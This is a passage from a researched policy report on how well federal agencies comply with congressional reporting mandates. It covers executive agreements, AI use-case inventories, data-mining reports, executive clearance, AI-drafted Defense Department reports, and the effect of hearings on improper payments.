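The analysts first matched filings to mandates by comparing the laws they cited, which worked for 22 percent of filings. Many filings had no usable citation. The analysts then gave a language model each filing and all the mandates listed for its agency, and asked which mandate fitted. They checked the model's answers against the citations, the wording and the agency's name, and ran another pass to find mandates listed under the wrong agency. This raised the share of filings matched to 62 percent, or 659 in total. The number of mandates with at least one filing rose from 92 to 266.

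Of the 3,297 mandates, 266, or about 8 percent, were matched to a filing. That share depends partly on the matching method, so it doesn't show that agencies ignored the other 92 percent. A better method had almost tripled the number of matched mandates without any agency depositing another report. The method may still have missed matches for some of the remaining filings, and some of the matches it made may be wrong. The analysts still planned to verify 426 matches that the language model had proposed.

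Many of the 3,297 mandates also don't require an agency to deposit a report. Some reports go to the exempt committees, and others go to committees under laws older than the act. The January 2026 edition of the list, the Clerk of the House's *Reports to Be Made to Congress* (2026), includes reports by GAO, which are exempt, and reports due only "if specified circumstances arise". It still includes a study of US participation in the Olympics that was due in July 2021, before the repository existed. Excluding such mandates could greatly change the share with a filing. If 2,000 of the mandates required no deposit and all 266 matches were among the rest, the share would be about 20 percent instead of 8.

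The official list has gaps as well. The analysts found no match on it for 395 filings, which they grouped into 298 distinct reports. Some of these are probably matching errors, but in the 68 cases with the strongest evidence of a gap, the filing cited a law that appears nowhere on the list. One of these filings was the Education Department's *Condition of Education*. Four agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, had no entries on the list.

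New laws also take time to appear on the list. The January 2026 edition covers acts only through Public Law 119-47. The fiscal 2026 NDAA is Public Law 119-60, so the edition omits the act's AI reporting requirements, including Section 1061.

Finally, one filing was enough for a mandate to count as matched, so an agency that owed a report every year and deposited only one would look the same as an agency that had deposited them all. An agency might also meet its duty to Congress by sending every report on time, yet keep the reports from the public by depositing none.

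The analysts tried strict and broad readings of which mandates the act covers. Under every reading, most of the mandates that plausibly required a deposit had none. The analysts attributed part of the shortfall to uncertainty about the act's scope rather than unwillingness to comply.

GPO publishes a table that is supposed to separate timely reports from late ones, as the act requires. According to GPO's guide to the collection, the table gives the date each report was due at GPO and the date the agency submitted it. The agency supplies the due date. These dates show how promptly an agency deposits a report with GPO, which normally happens 30 to 60 days after Congress gets it, but not whether Congress got it on time. A report the agency never wrote would not be in the table.

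### Measuring missing reports with an outside list

Researchers have come closer to measuring compliance in foreign policy, where someone outside the government had listed what agencies should have reported. The reports concern executive agreements, binding international agreements that a president makes without submitting them to the Senate as treaties. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the State Department to send Congress almost every such agreement within 60 days after it took effect.

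Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith (2020), in *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements*, tested whether the State Department was reporting executive agreements to Congress. Under the Freedom of Information Act, they requested the cover memos that the department attaches to agreements when it reports them. After a lawsuit and a settlement, they received 5,689 memos covering January 1989 to January 2017, which the department certified were all its unclassified memos from the period. They compared the memos with two government databases and with HeinOnline, a commercial collection built by the law librarian Igor Kavass. He had gathered agreements from the State Department and the National Archives, including many that the government had never published.

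Of the 8,050 agreements in the combined data, 2,361 had no cover memo, or 29 percent. A missing memo could mean that the department had failed to report an agreement, but the researchers considered other explanations:

- **Other agencies.** The US Trade Representative used a separate process for some agreements, and 45 percent of finance, trade and investment agreements had no memo. But these made up only 530 of the 2,361.
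- **Lost records.** The department had misfiled the memo for a 2014 security agreement that kept nearly 10,000 US troops in Afghanistan. It found the memos for some aid agreements with Afghanistan during an office move.
- **Exempt agreements.** The researchers examined a random sample of 92 agreements that had no memo. They found that 20 percent were treaties, 9 percent were nonbinding and 2 percent might have been exempt because they only carried out earlier agreements. They judged, with low confidence, that another 20 percent or so might have been too minor to report.

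Hathaway and colleagues estimated that well over a thousand agreements should have been reported and apparently were not, even if exemptions accounted for about half of the missing memos. The estimate is uncertain because the files are in a poor state. The researchers concluded that either the executive had persistently underreported to Congress or the State Department had wrongly certified that it had handed over every memo. Even in the second case, the department would have been unable to say reliably what it had sent.

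They also measured timeliness, using a State Department database with notes on which agreements the department had reported late. About 40 percent of the agreements from 2006 to 2013 had such a note. The State Department itself was the most common recorded source of delay, in 290 of 643 cases, followed by the Defense Department with 142.

Hollis (2026), in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, credits the study and a companion article with leading Congress to change the law. The amendments passed in December 2022 and took effect in September 2023. The State Department must now send Congress a monthly list of new agreements, and must report each agreement when officials conclude it and again when it takes effect. Other agencies have 15 days to give the department their agreements. The law also covers significant nonbinding instruments for the first time, according to the Congressional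 Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*. GAO must audit the system every three years for nine years.

The first of these audits, GAO's *International Commitments* (2026), covered October 2023 to March 2025. In that time the department reported 311 agreements and nonbinding instruments, 90 of them (29 percent) late at one or both stages. The late ones missed the deadline by an average of 2.3 monthly reports. Officials blamed late submissions from other agencies, slow mail from foreign partners, staff turnover and clerical errors. Hollis, who once worked in the State Department's treaty office, attributes the problem to officials advancing their careers by negotiating agreements and getting no credit for reporting them.

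The fall from about 40 percent to 29 percent does not prove that reporting improved, because the deadline changed from 60 days to the end of the following month, and GAO counted an agreement as late if it missed either of two stages. Hollis also argues that reporting has worsened since March 2025, when GAO's data end.

GAO had less evidence about missing reports, because its figure covers only agreements that the State Department did report. The department had no dedicated channel for staff to report violations, although the 2022 amendments required one. It also did not ask other agencies to confirm that they had submitted everything. GAO recommended that it do so, but the department refused. According to Hollis, one of its objections was that nobody had asked for anything similar for its 500 other mandated reports.

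The new law excludes nonbinding instruments made under defense or intelligence authorities, according to the Cato Institute's *Congress Can't Police Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About*. The Defense Department identified more than 6,000 nonbinding agreements in response to a lawsuit by the same three scholars.

### How much anyone can say about compliance

Agencies also miss many deadlines for writing regulations, although the evidence is old. *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (Atherley, 2015) examined 2,684 deadlines that Congress set between 1995 and 2014 and found that agencies missed about 1,400. A regulation is usually much harder to produce than a report, since agencies must normally let the public comment on a draft, and turning a proposed rule into a final one takes well over a year on average. These figures therefore cannot be used to estimate how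 many reports are late, but they suggest that a statutory deadline is often not enough to make an agency finish on time.

No one publishes an overall rate of compliance or timeliness for mandated reports, for the Defense Department or the government as a whole. Federal News Network noted in 2023 that nobody could say how many reports federal law required. The best available figures are for executive agreements. About three or four in ten of the agreements reported to Congress were late, and an unknown number never reached it. Reports on military AI come from a different department and have different deadlines, and there is no evidence that Congress receives them more or less reliably.

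The armed services committees could calculate the on-time rate themselves for reports with fixed due dates. Their spreadsheets already list the deadlines, so staff would only need to record when each report arrived and publish the result. The first Section 1066 report would be easy to check this way because it had a known due date of December 31, 2025.

Compliance with the contingent requirements is much harder to check, because a waiver that the Defense Department failed to report would not appear in a committee's files. Hathaway and colleagues could look for missing agreements because a librarian had collected copies from other sources. No one outside the department has a comparable list of waivers for autonomous weapons, so finding a missing notice would require access to the department's records.

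## How accurate and complete the reports are

A report can reach Congress on time and contain no false statements, but still mislead its readers by leaving things out. Suppose the Secretary of Defense's yearly list under Section 1066 correctly names five approved weapons. The committees still could not tell whether officials approved only five, or approved twelve and decided that seven were not lethal autonomous weapons, because the department itself interprets the definition of those weapons, writes the list and holds the files that would show what is missing.

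No Section 1066 report appears to be public, so outsiders can check only similar documents, such as the AI use-case inventories. In these, civilian agencies list the AI systems they use or plan to use. Agencies publish the inventories instead of sending them to a committee, but the officials who write them make the same choices about what to include as those who write reports to Congress.

### What the inventories leave out by law

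An executive order of December 2020 first required the inventories, and Congress added the requirement to the fiscal 2023 NDAA. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) lists the order's exemptions. The order does not apply to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or independent regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. Other agencies may leave out classified, sensitive or national security uses, AI research, and AI "embedded within common commercial products". The White House budget office's April 2025 guidance kept the exemption for defense and intelligence. The inventories therefore do not cover Maven or any other military system.

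In 2020, the exemption for commercial products seemed minor because it might have covered tools like a word processor's spelling checker. Lawrence and colleagues warned that an agency's reliance on ChatGPT could matter a great deal, depending on how staff used it. A later case at the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office associated with Elon Musk, supported this warning. Staff used ChatGPT to flag diversity programs that received federal money, and the office canceled a museum's $350,000 grant for a new heating and cooling system. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites court documents for these details. An official filling in an inventory could have called ChatGPT a common commercial product and left it out.

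The definition of AI includes any artificial system "designed to approximate a cognitive task", which could describe a lot of ordinary software. Each agency therefore has to decide which of its systems count as AI.

### Checking the lists against other records

Lawrence and colleagues searched for the inventories in October and November 2022, about eight months after agencies were due to post them. They began with 278 federal agencies and removed the exempt ones, which left 220. For each, they checked the web address where the inventory was supposed to be, ran web searches, searched the agency's site and checked the government's AI portal. They found nothing for 168 of them, either in the agency's own inventory or in its parent department's.

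That figure overstates the failure, because many of the 168 may have had no AI to list. Neither the order nor the guidance specified whether an agency with nothing to list should publish an empty inventory. The researchers therefore compared the inventories with a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that examines government procedure. The study had surveyed 142 agencies and identified those using or trying out machine learning in 2019. Of the 49 agencies and sub-agencies it identified, 23 had published no inventory. Some of the 23 may have dropped their systems by 2022 or had only exempt uses, but the comparison rules out a lack of AI as the explanation for most of them.

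The published inventories were not always complete. Lawrence and colleagues compared several of them with what the same agencies had disclosed elsewhere.

| Agency | What the inventory listed | What another record showed |
|---|---|---|
| Customs and Border Protection | Some AI uses, but not its face recognition system for travelers | The agency had a public website about the system and had published six privacy assessments of its border face-matching |
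| Department of Housing and Urban Development | No AI uses | The study of 142 agencies had found at least one |
| Department of Energy | 45 uses, all from three offices | A fourth office had advertised more than 60 AI projects in 2020 |

The people who compiled the inventory probably did not ask the right office about the border agency's system, or the office did not think the system belonged in the inventory. The agency is unlikely to have been hiding the system, since it described it on its own website. At the Energy Department, each of the three offices listed one employee as the contact for all its entries. Lawrence and colleagues thought these offices might have assigned someone to the job while the rest had not. They attribute most of the failures to a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership, made worse by vague instructions.

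An agency can also publish a required document that has almost no content. A separate order required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for regulating AI. Lawrence and colleagues identified 41 agencies that probably had to publish one, but found only five plans. The Energy Department wrote "None" in every section of its plan, but the Department of Health and Human Services identified 11 laws that let it regulate AI. The researchers also checked 45 requirements from two executive orders and one statute on AI. From public sources, they could verify that the government had carried out fewer than 40 percent of them, though it may have carried out some of the others without making that public.

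*Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, a Stanford HAI white paper, first presented these results in December 2022. Eight agencies, including the housing department, later posted an inventory or an explanation.

### What GAO found in 2023

A year later, GAO examined the inventories of 23 large civilian agencies. It left out the Defense Department, whose AI work it had recently audited separately. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that 20 agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, of which only about 200 were in operation. The other three reported none. Ten agencies had met all the AI requirements that applied to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt.

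The auditors also found that five of the 20 inventories had full information on every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors, such as a missing entry for whether a system was still in planning or already running. Two agencies had listed systems that they later decided were not AI.

These two sets of figures show that compliance is weak evidence of accuracy. Ten agencies met every requirement, but no more than eight could have had a flawless inventory, because only five had complete entries and three reported no uses. At least two agencies therefore met every requirement with a flawed inventory.

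GAO's auditors checked the entries against the instructions for writing them. This method reveals blank fields and mislabeled systems, but it is poorly suited to finding systems that an agency never entered. Lawrence and colleagues could find such systems because they started from outside records.

GAO recommended that 15 agencies correct their inventories. In response, the Department of Homeland Security provided its next inventory in March 2024, but GAO judged that gaps remained. Several other departments promised to finish their corrections by the end of 2024. GAO also recommended that the White House science office tell agencies which of them had to produce plans for regulating AI, but the office disagreed.

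### The inventories in 2025 and 2026

The lists have since grown much longer. For 2025 the White House budget office disclosed more than 3,600 active or planned uses, up 70 percent from the year before, according to Rogelberg. Some are uses a legislator would want to see listed. For example, the Federal Bureau of Prisons listed a system it was developing to assess how likely new inmates are to misbehave and to assign them security levels.

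Growth on this scale must partly reflect wider use of AI. But an agency will also report an increase when it first asks all its offices what AI they use, and the total does not separate the two causes. The low counts from small agencies are also hard to interpret. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, found that five large agencies accounted for more than half of all reported uses over three years, while 11 small agencies reported 2 percent of the 2025 total. Brookings attributes the low counts to slow adoption, citing staff shortages, caution, and trouble with procurement and funding. But staff shortages may also keep small agencies from listing all the AI they already use.

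A researcher could settle this for a few agencies by repeating Lawrence and colleagues' comparison, using purchase records or privacy assessments as the outside source. The 2019 survey is now too old to serve as that source because it predates the chatbots and coding assistants that federal employees use.

### California's empty inventory

A 2023 California law, Assembly Bill 302, required a similar but more specific inventory. It ordered the California Department of Technology to list every "high-risk automated decision system" that state agencies were using, developing or buying, and to report to the legislature each year. The department surveyed nearly 200 state bodies. In 2025, the news site CalMatters obtained the results and reported that none had declared a high-risk system.

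Yet the state's prison system used software that scores how likely people are to reoffend. During the pandemic, the state's unemployment agency used a fraud-scoring tool before suspending payments on about 1.1 million claims. The legislature's budget analyst later found that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate.

The wording of the law does not explain the result very well. A system counts as high-risk if it is used to "assist or replace" human decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the law gives criminal justice as an example. A score that a prison official only consults would still assist a decision. The unemployment agency has a slightly better argument, because the law's examples do not include unemployment benefits, but those examples are not meant to be exhaustive. An official could perhaps have reasoned that a score which never settles a case has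 no significant effect, but that reading would leave the word "assist" with little meaning.

The Department of Technology asked each agency to classify its own systems and accepted the answers without checking them. Its chief technology officer told CalMatters that the department knew only what agencies reported, and that even a signed contract did not show whether an agency was using a product. An agency would have had to describe a system's risks and safeguards to legislators only if it answered yes.

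The federal prison bureau listed its tool for scoring inmates, but California's prison system did not list its own. Federal officials first report whether a system is AI, whereas California officials had to decide whether their own system was dangerous enough to be called high-risk, and no one checked when they said it wasn't.

### The data-mining reports

Congress tried something like an AI inventory well before the current ones. The Federal Agency Data Mining Reporting Act of 2007 required any agency using or developing data mining to report to Congress every year. These reports had to cover more than Section 1066 requires. The agency had to describe each program, its technology and its data sources, and assess how well it worked and how it affected privacy and civil liberties. Agencies had to publish the reports, with a classified annex where necessary.

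The definition was much narrower than the title. A program counted as data mining only if it met three conditions:

- it searched databases for patterns or anomalies that might indicate terrorist or criminal activity
- the search did not start from a specific person or group
- its purpose was not solely to detect fraud, waste or abuse in government programs, or to protect government computers

A 2004 GAO survey, which used a broader definition, counted 199 data-mining efforts that agencies were running or planning. Most had aims such as improving services, catching improper payments or analyzing scientific data. Only about 30 were chiefly for finding criminals or terrorists, so the 2007 definition would have excluded most of the 199 based on their aims alone, regardless of how their searches worked.

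The second condition mattered most for surveillance. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, explained in reports under the act that analysts often use "link analysis", which starts from a known suspect and traces that person's contacts. Because such a search begins with a person, it did not count as data mining under the act. On the same reading, the act would not have covered the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, because analysts searched those records starting from a phone number they already suspected. The public learned of that program from a leak in 2013.

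The Departments of Homeland Security and the Treasury also published reports. Homeland Security's covered the system that border officers use to assess travelers and cargo, and gave far more detail than a list of names and dates. They suggest that a reporting requirement can produce useful disclosure about the programs it covers. Compliance across the government is harder to judge because only agencies that were mining data had to report. An agency that published no report may have had no such program, had one outside the definition, or ignored the law.

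Congress faces the same difficulty with the exclusions in Directive 3000.09. A committee may mistake a full and honest account of everything a definition covers for an account of the whole subject.

### Clearance before Congress sees a report

Other officials can change a report before it leaves the executive branch. The White House budget office reviews much of what agencies send to Congress. *Congressional Control of Agency Expertise* (Richardson 2019) describes two circulars that govern this review. Circular A-19 requires agencies to submit draft legislation, testimony and their views on bills for clearance. Circular A-11 sets similar controls on budget material and instructs witnesses not to volunteer personal opinions that conflict with the President's program.

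Clearance is meant to keep agencies in line with the President's policy and to let other agencies comment on matters they know about. Those comments can make a report more accurate. If the Defense Department wrote about the export of AI chips, for instance, the Commerce Department might catch its mistakes.

A mandated report is most subject to executive branch review when it comments on a bill or asks for money. A bare list of weapons and approval dates might pass unchanged. The AI Futures Steering Committee's report, due in January 2027, has to propose policy on advanced AI, so the White House has more reason to edit it. Richardson writes that the executive reviews its communications with Congress rigorously in the vast majority of cases and leaves out information that runs against its policy aims. His evidence is a set of cases, which does not show how often review changes the substance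 of a mandated report.

In one of those cases, readers can compare a cleared assessment with an uncleared one. In 1998 Congress told an independent panel on vocational education to send its findings directly to the committees. The panel reported in 2004 that vocational courses had raised students' earnings but had not improved their academic results. The White House budget office drew on the same findings, gave the program its lowest rating, "ineffective", and called for ending it. Because the committees also had the panel's report, their staff could see that the rating depended on counting academic results and discounting earnings, which they could not have learned from the rating alone.

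In another case, the agency's own head blocked the information. While Congress was debating a Medicare drug benefit in 2003, Medicare's chief actuary estimated that it would cost $551 billion over ten years, while Congress's own budget office estimated $395 billion. Members asked for the actuary's figures, but the head of the Medicare agency refused to release them, and the House passed its first version of the bill by 216 votes to 215. The law protected the actuary from dismissal without cause, but he obeyed the order to withhold his figures and spoke out only after the votes. An exemption from White House clearance would not have helped him, because the agency head was blocking the estimate, not the White House budget office.

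Congress sometimes writes such exemptions into law, and a few apply to the military. For example, the head of each armed service sends Congress a yearly list of "unfunded priorities", meaning items that the President's budget left out. Sections 251, 1061 and 1066 instead make the Secretary of Defense the author of the reports they require. An official who argued against approving a weapon has no separate report in which to say so. The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who takes part in both senior reviews of autonomous weapons, could warn Congress under an older law that allows, but does not require, members of the Joint Chiefs to make recommendations to Congress after informing the Secretary.

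Even a clear exemption from White House review may not prevent it. Richardson notes that executive branch lawyers often interpret these provisions to allow review, or at least comments that the reporting official can reject. No court had ruled directly on the question when he wrote.

### The defense strategy update of September 2026

Officials can also make a report misleading through their choice of topics, without violating a definition or altering a finding. For example, in 2026 the Defense Department reported its progress on the National Defense Strategy, which sets the military's priorities. Tucker found that the report's list of accomplishments masked depleted arsenals, the retreat from European defense, and "strategic distractions".

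This is a reporter's judgment rather than an audit, and the department could reply that a progress report is supposed to describe progress. But to judge whether a strategy is working, readers need to know whether the military has enough munitions to carry it out. A report that covers only the goals that are going well can be accurate but incomplete.

Less than two weeks earlier, senators from both parties had accused a Defense Department leader of being frustratingly opaque about the military's priorities, according to PBS News' *Bipartisan criticism from senators about Pentagon briefing on U.S. defense strategy* (2026). The senators could recognize evasion about munitions stocks and European defense because allies, contractors and journalists follow those subjects closely. Selective use of favorable facts would be much harder to spot in a report on autonomous weapons. The decision to stop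 publishing weapons-testing reports, which Terrill described in August, also removes one of the records that a skeptical reader could have used for comparison.

### Reports drafted by AI

Since 2026, a language model has written the first drafts of some of the department's reports to Congress. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, told an audience at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, in June that he could load the relevant papers into an AI tool and get a yearly report to Congress in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. Earlier in the year, Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, told a technology conference that a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, to generate a report. Rogelberg quotes Glassman as saying that the team told him a week later, "this is the best report we've written in the past five years."

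Two hundred hours is five weeks of full-time work for one person. With AI drafting the report, an office that receives an assignment late, with 60 days left before the deadline, could spend that time gathering facts instead of writing. If each of the 1,429 new requirements of fiscal 2020 had taken 200 hours, saving 195 hours on each would have freed about 134 people for a year. This is only a rough estimate, because Michael's figure describes one report and others may take far more or less time. According to TechRadar's *‘Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'*, Michael also argues that the reports are repetitive and that only a handful of people read them, which, if true, probably means that staff have more useful work to do.

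Drafting is only one cause of delay, though. Faster drafting with a language model doesn't shorten the months that officials can spend deciding which office is responsible for a requirement, or the wait for senior signatures.

The larger worry is accuracy, because a model can misstate a figure or invent a plausible one, and the error will be as well written as the rest. If staff give the model papers from the office that runs a program, the draft will probably repeat that office's view, and if they include last year's report, it may carry forward claims that are no longer true. When staff wrote these reports by hand, someone usually had to find each fact and might notice that two records disagreed. That work is part of the 200 hours, and neither official explained who does it now.

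Neither account shows that the reports improved. The team that praised Glassman's report had also produced it, and a report can be clearer and better organized than earlier ones but contain more mistakes. Short-staffed teams would benefit most from the tool, but they also have the least time to check what it writes.

Little is known about the review these drafts get. TechRadar reports that the department expects staff to review AI output before they submit it and holds them responsible for it, but cites no rule or official. Rogelberg asked the department for comment and got no response. Other offices presumably still clear the reports as usual, although a senior official who reads a polished draft may not check its figures against the files. Michael did not say whether his five hours included any checking. Neither official named a report, so the committees cannot tell which of the reports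 they received to examine more closely.

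## Whether Congress reads the reports and whether agencies change

Nobody routinely records who reads mandated reports. Emil Michael claimed that only a handful of people do, but he gave no count and was arguing for spending less staff time on the reports. The most direct evidence comes from GAO, which asked the committees about fifty years ago.

### Who reads the reports

In 1973, at the request of the chairman of the House Committee on Government Operations, GAO discussed agencies' recurring reports with 36 congressional committees. It had an inventory of about 750 such reports. The committees named 54 that they could do without, 30 of them required by law. They differed in their evaluations of another 102, including seven that some committees wanted to end and others wanted to keep.

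These answers show which reports committees wanted to keep, not which ones they read. Keeping a report requires almost nothing of a committee, because the agency writes it at its own expense, and the chairman may want it on hand in case a program goes wrong.

Eight years later, GAO (1981) found that Congress had no system for following up on late reports or for checking whether anyone used the reports it received. About 50 committees received some 4,000 reports a year, and a single committee could receive reports under as many as 386 separate requirements. GAO said it did not try to measure how many of these reports anyone used.

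A report might go unused because it arrives late. Of 1,132 reports due in fiscal 1979, half reached the House more than 180 days late. A committee that has already voted on a program's budget has little use for a report on how the program did the year before.

The importance of reading a report also depends on what kind of report it is. The political scientist John Johannes divided mandated reports into three types in a 1977 chapter that GAO drew on. Policy-making reports study a problem and recommend legislation. "Post facto" reports describe what an agency has already done. Advance notifications tell Congress what an agency is about to do, and sometimes require the agency to wait. For example, the Secretary of Defense once had to notify Congress before building any reserve facility that cost more than $175,000, and could not spend the money for 30 days. A staff member who read that notice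 promptly could still stop the project.

The main AI requirements give readers no such chance. The AI Futures Steering Committee's report is a policy-making report, and the yearly lists of autonomous weapons, the waiver notices and the briefings on changes to Directive 3000.09 all come after the fact.

### Technical staff and classified annexes

Congress also needs people who can understand the reports. In 1974 GAO described meeting Congress's information needs as "substantially a 'people' problem rather than a computer or mechanical problem", because Congress needed knowledgeable staff to frame questions and interpret the answers. Congress gave up one source of this expertise in 1995, when it stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which had employed scientists and engineers to advise it. GAO has taken over part of that work.

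Some of the AI reports take more expertise to understand than others. Any staff member can read a list of weapons and approval dates. A reader needs more knowledge to notice that a weapon approved two years ago now runs on a different model, or to judge whether the steering committee's forecast of paths to AGI is plausible. A committee without a specialist can ask GAO, the Congressional Research Service, a university or a company for help, but only if it can show them the report.

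Classification often limits what Congress can do with a report. Members may see classified material because of their office, but their aides need security clearances, and both normally have to read it in a secure room. They can't send a classified annex to a machine-learning researcher to ask whether the test results make sense, or quote from it at a public hearing. If the Secretary of Defense listed the names of all the weapons in the classified annex to the Section 1066 report, the committees would have the names but couldn't share them with most of the people who could help them use the information.

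Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, argues that AI makes this old problem worse. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), she describes national security agencies as one black box, because outsiders cannot see what they do, and AI systems as a second, because even the officials who use them may not be able to explain how the systems reach their results. Congress has usually dealt with secrecy by getting a few members and staff access to classified information, assuming that officials can tell them what is going on. With AI, cleared staff could get every document they ask for and still not learn why a system picked a target, because nobody in the department knows either.

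Her argument applies less to reports on decisions than to reports on systems. Officials can explain why they waived a review even if the weapon's software is opaque, so a waiver notice can still be informative. But readers of the model assessments under Section 1533 would have to judge whether the department's tests provide any reliable evidence of how a model behaves.

### Which reports Congress ends and which it restores

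Congress has sometimes shown which reports it values by keeping or restoring them. The Federal Reports Elimination and Sunset Act of 1995 ended some reports outright and set many others to lapse about four years later. Committees then began to save some of them. The best known is the Federal Reserve's twice-yearly report on monetary policy. The requirement lapsed in 2000, and Congress restored it that December.

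The Federal Reserve chair testifies to the banking committees when the monetary policy report comes out, and investors study both the report and the testimony. The episode suggests that at least some reports have readers willing to go to the trouble of passing a law. But the reports that lapsed for good may also have had readers, who had less influence or found the same facts elsewhere. Members may also have mainly wanted the Federal Reserve hearing and not read the report itself.

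In 1984 the White House budget office asked agencies which congressional reporting requirements to drop or simplify, then sent Congress 240 proposals. Congress adopted only 23, in a 1986 act. GAO's *Congressional Reports* (1988) traced the refusals partly to poor preparation. According to a Senate aide, only one of at least 29 agencies had contacted the relevant committee about its proposals. GAO found that 98 proposals came with no justification and 135 with an inadequate one. One agency wanted to drop a report because another report would include the same information, but it had also proposed dropping the other report.

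Congress accepted five of the seven proposals that GAO considered well justified, compared with about 18 of the other 233. Seven is a very small sample, and the well-justified proposals may have concerned reports that were easier to drop. Still, the pattern is consistent with committees agreeing to give up a report once an agency convinces them they will not lose the information. Committees that never looked at any reports would have had little reason to resist the other proposals.

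Other requirements seem to survive because nobody bothers to repeal them. In 1978, after Turkey had seized northern Cyprus, Congress ordered a report every two months on developments there. The requirement was still in force in 2016, although the White House budget office said the reports had contained nothing new for years (Dionne 2016, *Report Stalemate*). NASA had to submit a yearly report on an outreach program that Congress had never funded.

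A 2010 law required agencies to look for such reports every year, consult the committees that received them, and propose changes through the White House budget office. GAO's *Federal Reports* (2017) found that the budget office published lists of proposals only in 2012, 2014 and 2016, with 523 new proposals in all. A 2014 act ended or changed 51 reporting requirements, including 34 that agencies had proposed changing through this process.

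Congress changed the process again in December 2024. The *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024* (2024) requires each agency to list in its yearly budget justification every recurring report it submits, and to identify those it considers outdated or duplicative. For each of these, the agency must recommend a change and explain what it understands the report's purpose to be. It must keep sending the report until Congress changes the requirement.

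The new lists could also help outsiders check compliance. The Congressional Research Service's *Proposed Changes to Statutory Process for Reexamination of Congressional Reporting Requirements* (2024) pointed out that the word "submitted" might exclude reports that an agency owes but has not sent. On that reading, the Defense Department's list should include the Section 1066 report only if the department has sent one. If the report is not on the list, a committee or a journalist would have good reason to ask whether the department missed the deadline, although whoever compiled the list might have overlooked the report. The lists probably won't help with waiver notices, which may not count as recurring reports.

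Reports also take up staff time that agencies could spend on their programs. Ho, Karthik and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem as part of a wider debate over whether too much process has weakened government. They describe their survey of all fifty state codes as the first empirical assessment of reporting requirements, although GAO had been counting federal requirements and asking about their usefulness for decades. There is still little research on what such requirements achieve.

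### Improper payments and the effect of hearings

Agencies might not change their behavior even if committee staff read every report. The closest evidence concerns congressional hearings. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025) uses improper payments as its outcome because they can be compared across agencies and both parties want to reduce them. Improper payments are those that an agency should not have made or that it made in the wrong amount, such as tax refunds sent without the required checks and Medicare payments for unnecessary treatment. They totaled $247 billion in fiscal 2022.

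An agency estimates its improper payments by checking a sample of the previous year's payments. Dividing the improper amount by total payments gives a rate that can be compared across agencies of different sizes. Ban and Hill collected these rates for fiscal years 2000 to 2021, although many agencies' figures start later. They also identified every hearing on improper payments and noted which agencies had sent witnesses.

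Their main model can be written as follows, where *i* is an agency and *t* is a year:

rate(*i*,*t*) = α(*i*) + δ(*t*) + β × hearing(*i*,*t*) + γ × years since last hearing(*i*,*t*) + ε(*i*,*t*)

The term α accounts for each agency's usual rate, so the model does not compare the Treasury, at around 20 percent, directly with an agency below 1 percent. The term δ accounts for whatever affected all agencies in a given year, such as a recession or a new law. β measures the change in the year of the hearing. γ measures the change with each later year, and should be negative if hearings work. ε is the variation the model does not explain.

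Ban and Hill found that an agency's improper payment rate fell by about 0.1 percentage points a year after a congressional hearing. When they repeated the analysis for individual programs, the rate fell by about 0.17 points a year. For a federal highway program with $697 million in improper payments in 2021, they calculated that a 0.2-point reduction would save $99 million, leaving about $598 million in improper payments. Across the government, the average program's rate rose from 4.0 percent in 2005 to 5.9 percent in 2021, despite dozens of hearings.

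The rate also seemed to rise in the year of the hearing, by about 0.6 points for agencies, though that estimate is very uncertain. Ban and Hill think the rise more likely came from officials looking harder for past improper payments after Congress questioned them than from agencies making more of them. This is plausible because an agency checks a year's payments after the year ends, so a hearing that year can still affect how carefully it checks. The later declines also fit this explanation.

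The same thing could happen with AI. If Congress sets up the proposed repository of failures and near misses in military AI, the number of recorded failures will probably rise at first, even if the systems are getting safer. If a committee treated the first year's increase as a sign of failure, officials would learn to record less.

The estimated size of a hearing's effect depends heavily on the method. When Ban and Hill estimated a single average difference between the years before and after a hearing, instead of a steady trend, the rate was 1.5 percentage points lower afterwards, which would be a substantial improvement on an average of 5.9 percent. A newer estimator, designed to avoid comparing agencies that have just had a hearing with agencies that had one earlier, showed no substantial effect, though with wide margins of error. Most of the estimates suggest some decline, but they don't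 establish its size.

Committees also don't summon agencies at random. If they summon an agency after an unusually bad year, its rate might have fallen anyway as the agency returned to normal. Ban and Hill found that earlier changes in the rate did not predict a hearing. This makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a committee might act on something the rate doesn't capture, such as news that an agency has begun a reform.

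Other tools did no better. Ban and Hill examined 75 House Appropriations Committee reports (not mandated reports) that mentioned improper payments. Improper payment rates fell slightly afterwards at the agencies the committee had singled out, but the estimates were too uncertain to conclude that the reports had any effect. Average rates fell from about 5 percent in 2009 to 3.75 percent in 2013, after an executive order and a new statute, but did not fall similarly after later statutes. Laws and orders are harder to test than hearings because they apply to every agency at once, leaving none for comparison.

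### Agency problems that hearings helped fix

Feinstein reached a more favorable conclusion from a broader set of problems. He collected 14,431 "infractions", meaning criticisms of agencies in inspector general reports, GAO's lists of top challenges and newspaper editorials. He recorded whether Congress held a hearing on each one within a year and whether it reappeared in the data the following year. Infractions that got a hearing were 18.5 percent less likely to recur than similar ones that did not. The data averaged 656 infractions a year, and Feinstein estimated that hearings prevented about 47 from recurring.

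One of Feinstein's examples began with defective Firestone tires, which caused more than a hundred deaths. In 2000 Congress ordered the federal highway safety agency to build, by mid-2002, a system for collecting defect reports. The agency fell behind, and members of a House subcommittee sharply criticized its administrator at a hearing in 2002. Nine months later the first phase of the system was complete. The timing suggests that the hearing helped, but the agency might have finished around then anyway, so he compared thousands of cases.

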